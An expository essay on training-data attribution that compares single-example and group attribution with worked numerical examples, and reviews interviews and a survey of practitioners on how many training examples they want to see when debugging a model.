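A group's score can hide the example that a developer most needs to see. Suppose that in a group of 100 examples, removing any one of 99 would raise the loss by 0.01, removing the remaining one would lower it by 0.99, and these effects are additive. The group's effect is $99 \times 0.01 - 0.99 = 0$, so a developer who saw only this score would ignore the group and keep the harmful example.

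Reporting the spread of the scores helps, but one number may not be enough:

| Group of 100 examples | Sum | Standard deviation | Positive total | Negative total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 at +0.01, one at −0.99 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.99 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 50 at +0.10, 50 at −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | +5 | −5 | −0.10 |

The standard deviation shows that the last two groups contain opposing effects, but not that the developer should inspect one example in the second group and look for a way to split the third. A useful report would therefore give the positive and negative totals, the most extreme members in each direction and a few random members, so that the extremes don't give a false impression of the rest. If the developer has retrained without the group, the report should also give the measured effect next to the sum, because a gap between them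 suggests interactions between examples or errors in the individual scores.

Even a single document is a group of words in which opposing effects can cancel. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes an attempt to trace a small language model's toxic output to its training documents. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The scores had failed to distinguish toxic passages from common words and from odd tokens in harmless text. The researchers then corrected for influence on non-toxic text and selected 2% of the tokens, in places where high scores clustered. Penalising these tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. Penalising text is a stronger measure than leaving it out, so the smaller units may not explain all of the improvement.

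### Different groupings of the same data

The choice of groups can also change the explanation. Suppose a bird classifier was trained on photographs of sparrows and finches from two websites. The numbers below show how many test errors would be corrected by removing each part of the data, and a negative number means that the removal would add errors. As before, the effect of removing several parts together is the sum of their separate effects.

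| | Website 1 | Website 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Finches | −9 | +1 | −8 |
| Total | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Grouping by class suggests that the sparrow photographs are at fault, while grouping by source suggests that neither website is. Both sets of totals are correct, but only grouping by both class and source shows that the problem is the first website's sparrows. A developer who relied on the class totals might discard the second website's sparrows, which are useful.

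*GRASP* (2026) gives two such views of the same language-model training data, using performance on a set of science questions as the target. By topic, knowledge-rich subjects helped performance, while generic web categories hurt it. By format, articles were more useful than notices, support pages and FAQs. These views suggest different filters, and neither shows whether to keep a support page about chemistry. The paper also scales the positive and negative scores separately, so its charts show each category's share of the help or harm but not whether the help outweighed the harm.

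As shell company attacks show, a group's Shapley value can depend on how other people divide their data. The leave-group-out effect doesn't, because removing a set of examples has the same result however the remaining data are divided. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee and colleagues require a group's value to have the same property. They prove that, together with the usual conditions for fair credit, this leaves only one possible value, the sum of the members' individual Shapley values. Under this rule, people can no longer increase their credit by splitting their data, but they can still do so by copying it.

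### Clusters without a name

Gradient clusters are good at collecting examples that affect a model in similar ways, but people may not be able to say what the members have in common. For the last layer of a classifier, Wang and colleagues show that the similarity between two examples' gradients is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ is the model's internal representation of an example, $y$ is its label written as a vector, and $p$ is the model's predicted probabilities. Two examples therefore have similar gradients if the model represents them similarly and makes similar errors on them. Neither condition requires a resemblance that a person would notice. When Ley and colleagues found that gradient clusters worked better than clusters of raw inputs, they judged them by retraining and by how well they exposed wrong labels, not by whether anyone could describe them.

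Clusters of raw inputs or concepts are often easier to name, but the name may be wrong. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* treats a readable label as a hypothesis, because a text's structure, source and word choice can each produce the same score. A developer who thinks a cluster harms a model because it contains legal language can test this by training with and without new legal documents from other sources. If the new documents do no harm, the cluster's effect probably came from something else its members shared.

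*Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes making influence easier to trace by training a model whose predictions pass through learned prototypes, which represent patterns in the training data. They could help with audits and licensing if they corresponded to particular sources and people could interpret them, but the paper leaves both to future work.

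## What practitioners chose when asked

Retraining can show that a group of examples matters to a model, but not whether a developer would want to see the group. Researchers based mainly at the University of Tübingen interviewed and then surveyed practitioners about what they wanted. The results favour showing people several examples instead of one, but it is less clear that they favour group attribution.

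### Ten interviews

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed six developers and four end users of machine-learning systems in fields such as health care, human resources and self-driving cars. The researchers found them through their own network and spoke to each for 30 to 60 minutes. None of the ten was familiar with training-data attribution, so their opinions were first reactions to the idea.

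The clearest support for groups came from one developer of health care prediction models. This developer doubted that a single training example would be informative when the dataset is large, and preferred to see relevant data at a "collection level". A collection could be a given group, such as one hospital's records, or a discovered group, such as a cluster of similar patients. The researchers also noted that developers usually spoke of training examples in the plural. This is weak evidence for groups, because someone who checks labels one at a time would also talk about "wrong labels".

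The interviewees also described what they look for in training data. Most of them did not discuss units of attribution, so the last column below is an inference from the kind of data involved.

| What interviewees looked for | Who mentioned it | Unit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Two developers | Single examples |
| Outliers | Two developers | Single examples |
| Examples similar to the test case | Two developers and one end user | A ranked list |
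| Examples near or far from the boundary between classes | Two developers | A ranked list |
| Outdated records | One developer | A given group, such as one year's data |
| Data in the wrong units or format | Three developers | A given group, such as one source |
| Differences between the training data and the data the model now sees | Two developers | A given group, such as one period |
| Missing entries or labels | Most of the developers | Neither |

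A developer can find blank entries with a simple check, without attribution. For the other faults, whether to attribute to single examples or to groups depends on how the fault arose. An annotator's slip affects one example, whereas a hospital that records height in metres instead of centimetres affects all of its records.

Another developer complained about training noise, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to the data fixed a fault or the new run just happened to go better. This noise gives developers a practical reason to prefer changes with large effects.

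### Two debugging tasks

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used the same interviews as the first stage of a larger study. They knew of no earlier attribution research that had involved actual users to find out what they needed. (The abstract of a 2025 revision gives six interviewees instead of ten, probably because it counts only the six developers.)

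For the second stage, they ran an online survey of people who had built machine-learning models. They recruited participants through their contacts, who passed the link on, and through advertisements on X and LinkedIn. Each participant was paid €25. They discarded three poor-quality responses, which left 31 participants. Most had one to five years of machine-learning experience, and the group included people from both industry and universities.

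Participants imagined that they worked for a company that had just acquired a tool for tracing a model's errors to its training data. They used a mock-up of this tool in two tasks:

- **Birds.** An image network had learned to tell ten species apart from 300 photographs, about 30 per species. It was right on 57% of test photographs.
- **Credit.** A logistic regression model recommended whether to approve a loan. It had learned from 800 past applications, each described by six features such as the applicant's age and the size of the loan, and was right on 68% of test cases. Approving every application would have done about as well, because 70% of the loans in this public dataset have the label "good".

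In each task, the tool showed one mistake, which the researchers drew at random from a small set of common ones. Beside it were training examples relevant to the mistake, with the predicted effect of doing something about them. Participants could vary three settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Action | Remove the examples, change their labels, or give them ten times the weight |
| Metric | The loss, the probability of the correct class, or the probability of the class that the model predicted |
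| Number of examples | Any number from one to ten |

These settings allow 90 combinations. One of them, removing a single example and measuring the loss, is the usual leave-one-out effect. The researchers encouraged participants to explore the options and then submit the combination most useful for understanding the error. Participants also explained in writing why they thought the model had gone wrong, how they would fix it and why they had chosen their settings.

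### Ten examples, and never one

The percentages in the paper correspond to 30 choices in the bird task and 31 in the credit task:

| Number of examples chosen | Birds | Credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 to 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 39 |

Nobody chose the leave-one-out effect. Eleven choices combined removal and the loss with several examples.

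For the action, participants chose extra weight 24 times, removal 23 times and a change of label 14 times. For the metric, they chose the loss 29 times and each of the two probabilities 16 times. Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically significant preference for any action or metric, reporting a p-value of 1 for every option.

That p-value is hard to reconcile with the bird task, in which 18 people chose the loss, nine chose the probability of the correct class and three chose the probability of the predicted class. If people had no preference, we would expect ten of each. The standard chi-squared test gives

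$$\chi^2 = \frac{(18-10)^2 + (9-10)^2 + (3-10)^2}{10} = 11.4$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. Even after a correction for nine tests (three settings, each tested on the two tasks separately and together), it is about 0.03. The bird task therefore does suggest a preference for the loss. The credit task does not, since there the loss got 11 choices and the two probabilities got 7 and 13. For the action, the same calculation agrees with the paper that neither task shows a clear preference.

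### Do practitioners prefer groups?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is a clear need for group attribution. They tested whether people chose each number of training examples more often than they would by picking at random, and ten passed easily. This supports a preference for ten examples, but it doesn't show that people preferred more than one example to a single one.

The menu itself made it likely that few people would choose a single example, because nine of the ten options showed more than one. If all 31 participants had picked a number at random, the probability that none of them would have picked one is

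$$0.9^{31} \approx 0.04$$

Nobody chose a single example, but this is only modest evidence that people avoided single examples on purpose. Still, if a tenth of developers wanted just one example, a sample of 31 would include none of them only 4% of the time, so the true share is probably below a tenth if these participants resemble other developers. They may not, since many came through the researchers' own contacts. Each person also made up to two choices, so the 61 choices are not independent.

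The small size of the datasets strengthens the result. The developer who asked for collections was worried about large datasets, where one example among millions seldom matters. The survey used 300 photographs and 800 loan applications, and nobody settled for a single example even though single examples are most likely to matter in datasets that small.

It is less clear what participants were choosing between, because the screen showed examples ranked by their individual effects alongside a number for their combined effect. The researchers altered each training example on its own and retrained the model. They kept the examples that had a statistically significant effect on the error, sorted them by how much the alteration helped, and took the top ten. Because individual effects do not always add up, they then retrained with all the chosen examples altered together and displayed that effect.

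Moving the setting from one to ten changed two things at once. It showed nine more examples, and it replaced the effect of one example with the joint effect of ten. A person who chose ten might have wanted either, or something else:

| Possible reason for choosing ten | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| To compare several examples and look for a pattern | A ranked list |
| To see an effect that is large enough to trust | A joint effect for the group |
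| To submit the largest improvement on offer | Any change to the data that works |
| To see as much as the tool allows | A longer list, or a summary of a larger group |

Only the wish for a trustworthy effect clearly calls for group attribution. A ranked list of ten examples is still single-example attribution, and existing tools provide such lists. Seekr's *Training data attribution*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a tool that lists the question-and-answer pairs that most influenced a fine-tuned model's response and marks each pair's influence as high, medium or low.

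At least some participants tried all the options and submitted the one that improved performance most, although the task was to find the information that best explained the error. Altering ten examples that each help on their own will usually help more than altering one, so participants who did this would tend to choose ten, whether or not ten examples are easier to understand. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many people used this strategy.

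Ten was also the most the tool could show, a limit the researchers set to keep the computation manageable, so some people who chose ten might have preferred 30. Others clearly did not want the maximum, since 22 of the 61 choices were for fewer than ten, and five was the second most popular number.

Finally, the tool never showed participants a score for a group that a developer could name, such as a class, a source or a cluster. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend research into groupings that make sense to users, such as all the examples of one class, but the participants' choices are not evidence for this proposal. Participants also never saw a joint set, which might have contained examples outside the top ten.

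### Overview, reliability and size

In their written answers, participants who chose several examples often said they wanted an overview of the error. They had a hunch about what had gone wrong and expected the examples to show whether it was right. They wanted enough variety to reveal a pattern, but few enough examples to "keep the analysis manageable".

A calculation supports this reason. Suppose a tenth of the training photographs include a branch, and a developer suspects that the model relies on branches. If the tool shows one influential photograph, it would have a branch by chance 10% of the time. If the tool shows five, at least four would have a branch by chance only about 0.05% of the time. Five examples are therefore enough to confirm a strong pattern. For a weaker pattern, ten are much better than five. At least two photographs out of five would have a branch by chance 8% of the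 time, but at least four out of ten would have one only 1.3% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the developer thought of branches before looking at the photographs. Someone who searches for a shared feature after looking has many chances to find one. With 20 unrelated features, each present in a tenth of the photographs, the probability that at least one appears in four or more of ten photographs is about 23%. The examples also have to differ from one another, because ten near-copies of the same photograph would all share the same branch and provide little more evidence than one.

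A developer can compare ten photographs without knowing the joint effect of removing them all, so the wish for an overview is a reason to make the ranked list longer and more varied. Practitioners might also choose differently if each example took a long time to read, since ten legal contracts would take hours to get through and ten photographs of birds take seconds.

Some participants also preferred groups because they thought a group's effect was more trustworthy than a single example's, and they wanted the group to be large enough for its score to be meaningful. The argument from training noise supports this preference only when the ten examples are measured together, because showing ten separate scores on the same screen doesn't make them more reliable.

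Participants also gave a reason to keep groups small. Removing many examples to fix one error may change how the model behaves elsewhere, and the explanation might no longer apply to the model that made the error. This was a realistic worry in the bird task, because if all ten examples belonged to one species, removing them would take away about a third of that species' photographs.

Single examples might have been more popular with participants if the researchers had used better scores to choose them. The researchers used a significance test from Nguyen, Seo and Oh's earlier work on training noise, with the usual cut-off of 0.05, and applied it to three saved versions of the model. Among 300 photographs, a well-calibrated test with this cut-off would select about 15 even if none of them had any effect, more than enough to fill a list of ten. Some of the photographs on the list may therefore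 have been there by chance, and a participant who looked only at the top one could have found it irrelevant and added more.

### Data that the model never had

Many participants blamed the errors on data missing from the training set. They suggested that there were too few photographs of a species, that the photographs were too alike, or that some classes had far more examples than others. They proposed collecting new data or creating it by altering existing examples. Nguyen and colleagues count 26 responses that called for this kind of explanation, compared with 11 for the leave-group-out effect on the loss and none for the leave-one-out effect.

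Neither single-example nor group attribution identifies missing data, since both consider only examples in the training data. If a classifier mistakes a young gull for another bird because its training data included no young gulls, the most influential examples may all be correctly labelled photographs of adult birds, and removing them would not help the model recognise young gulls.

Attribution can still help once someone has guessed what the training set is missing and found candidate examples to add. The influence function needs only an example's gradient, so it can estimate the effect of adding an example from outside the training set. A developer with a folder of new bird photographs could score each one and add the most useful. Scoring them one at a time could favour near-copies of each other, so an estimate that includes interactions between examples would be safer.

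The survey tested this idea only indirectly. The researchers could not predict which new data each participant would want, so they offered extra weight for existing examples instead. Giving a photograph ten times the weight is like adding nine exact copies. This increases its influence on the model but does not make the dataset more varied, so participants who wanted more varied data had no way to choose it.

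The complaint about missing data may also be more common in this survey than elsewhere. Thirty photographs per species is very little for telling similar birds apart, and the network got 43% of the test photographs wrong, so "collect more data" was a reasonable answer. A developer of a language model trained on trillions of words might be more likely to suspect that the data contains harmful or repetitive text than that it lacks useful text.

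In four responses, participants asked for a different kind of grouping, of test cases rather than training examples. They wanted to see similar mistakes together because a single mistake may be one instance of a wider problem.

### Preference and usefulness

The survey recorded which information people thought was useful. It did not measure whether they found the cause of the error, how long they took, whether their proposed fix would have worked or how much they trusted the model afterwards. Measuring these would have been hard because the mistakes came from real models and nobody knew their true causes.

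One participant in the bird task preferred the loss because it "contains information on all classes". But the network used the standard classification loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct species. This loss contains exactly the same information as $p$, which was another of the options offered. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other nine species. The participant's reason was therefore mistaken, and people could be similarly mistaken about how many examples help them.

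Seeing more examples could make some faults harder to find. Suppose one mislabelled photograph caused the error and is at the top of the list. A developer who sees only that photograph will probably notice the wrong label, but one who sees ten might notice that most have a green background and blame that instead. If the background were the cause, seeing ten photographs would help.

Neither the interviews nor the survey compared how well people work with one example and with several. An experiment to settle the question could plant a known fault in the training data and randomly assign developers to different explanations of the resulting error:

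1. The highest-scoring example, with its own score.
2. The ten highest-scoring examples, each with its own score.
3. The same ten examples, with only their joint effect.
4. A joint set of ten, with its joint effect.

Comparing people who see one example with people who see ten would test whether a longer list helps. Comparing the two versions of the same ten examples would test whether reporting a joint effect helps. The survey could not separate that from the number of examples. The best explanation may depend on the kind of fault, so the experiment would need at least two kinds, such as a single wrong label and a misleading feature shared by many photographs.

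It would also need many more people. Suppose half of the developers find the fault with one explanation and 70% find it with another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, each condition needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5 + 0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.5)^2} \approx 90$$

participants. Four conditions would take about 360, more than eleven times as many as the survey had, although giving each person several faults to find would reduce the number.

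### What end users want

The survey included only people who had built models, so it provides no evidence about how many examples an end user would choose. The main evidence about end users comes from the four who took part in the 2023 interviews. Two worked in human resources and used chatbots, and two worked in health care, including a doctor who used a model to support diagnosis.

Developers and end users had different problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers spent much of their time cleaning and collecting data. They regarded the training data as the most important influence on a model's performance, and they could change it. End users mostly could not change the data, and the two who worked in human resources did not know what data their chatbots had learned from. The end users' main difficulty was knowing when to trust an answer. One explained that it is hard to judge a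 chatbot's reply on a subject you are trying to learn about.

The doctor was curious about training data but called it a "luxury" for which there was no time, and thought a back-and-forth exchange with the system was unrealistic. Heat maps over X-rays had not helped much, because a highlighted region of the lung does not explain why the model diagnosed one condition there and not another. The doctor would have been interested in seeing training cases similar to the patient's. These would be single examples, but not necessarily influential ones. A similar case with a confirmed diagnosis could help a doctor check the model's answer even if removing that case from the training data would not have changed that answer.

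The chatbot users were interested in examples that added information about their request or showed them how to ask better questions. Leave-one-out and leave-group-out effects are not designed to find such examples. These answers come from only four people, so they show some of what end users want but not how common each wish is. There is also little research on developers. Degen, Min and Nagaraja, in *How to explain it to data scientists?*, observe that few studies have examined the explanations people in particular roles need.

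Another option is to describe the training dataset as a whole. In the University of Manitoba's *Data-Centric Explanations* project, Anik and Bunt studied using such descriptions to help people critique AI systems. A dataset description might suit someone who wants to know whether a hiring model learned from people like them, since it does not depend on tracing any particular decision.

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, reviewed what users of language models might want from attribution, and what writers, artists and others whose work ends up in training data might want. They use the term broadly, for any acknowledgement that a model used a work to produce an output. Their framework draws on existing literature, not a user study, but it helps explain why one unit of attribution is unlikely to suit everyone.

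A creator who mainly wants to be paid may be content with a blanket licence for a whole collection, which needs no score for each work. A creator who wants to build a reputation needs readers to see their name next to their own contribution, so credit to the collection is not enough. Users of a language model may want a specific source to check a claim or avoid accidental plagiarism. They need no source for common knowledge, such as the colour of grass. Wührl and colleagues therefore propose that creators, users and the companies between them negotiate the form of attribution separately for each use.

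They also point out that tracing an output to a document requires knowing which datasets the model was trained on, which commercial developers often do not disclose. *Training Data Attribution*, a June 2024 report based on research that the Future of Life Foundation commissioned, predicts that most AI companies will use attribution privately to improve their models instead of offering it to the public. Showing people individual training examples could help competitors, reveal private information and expose a company to lawsuits over how it obtained the data.

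The report suggests that companies could avoid some of these risks by naming the source of an influential example without showing its text. An end user would learn that a particular newspaper or website had influenced an answer, while the company's developers could still inspect the individual articles. End users would get a coarser explanation because of what the company was willing to disclose, even if a single article would have been more useful to them.
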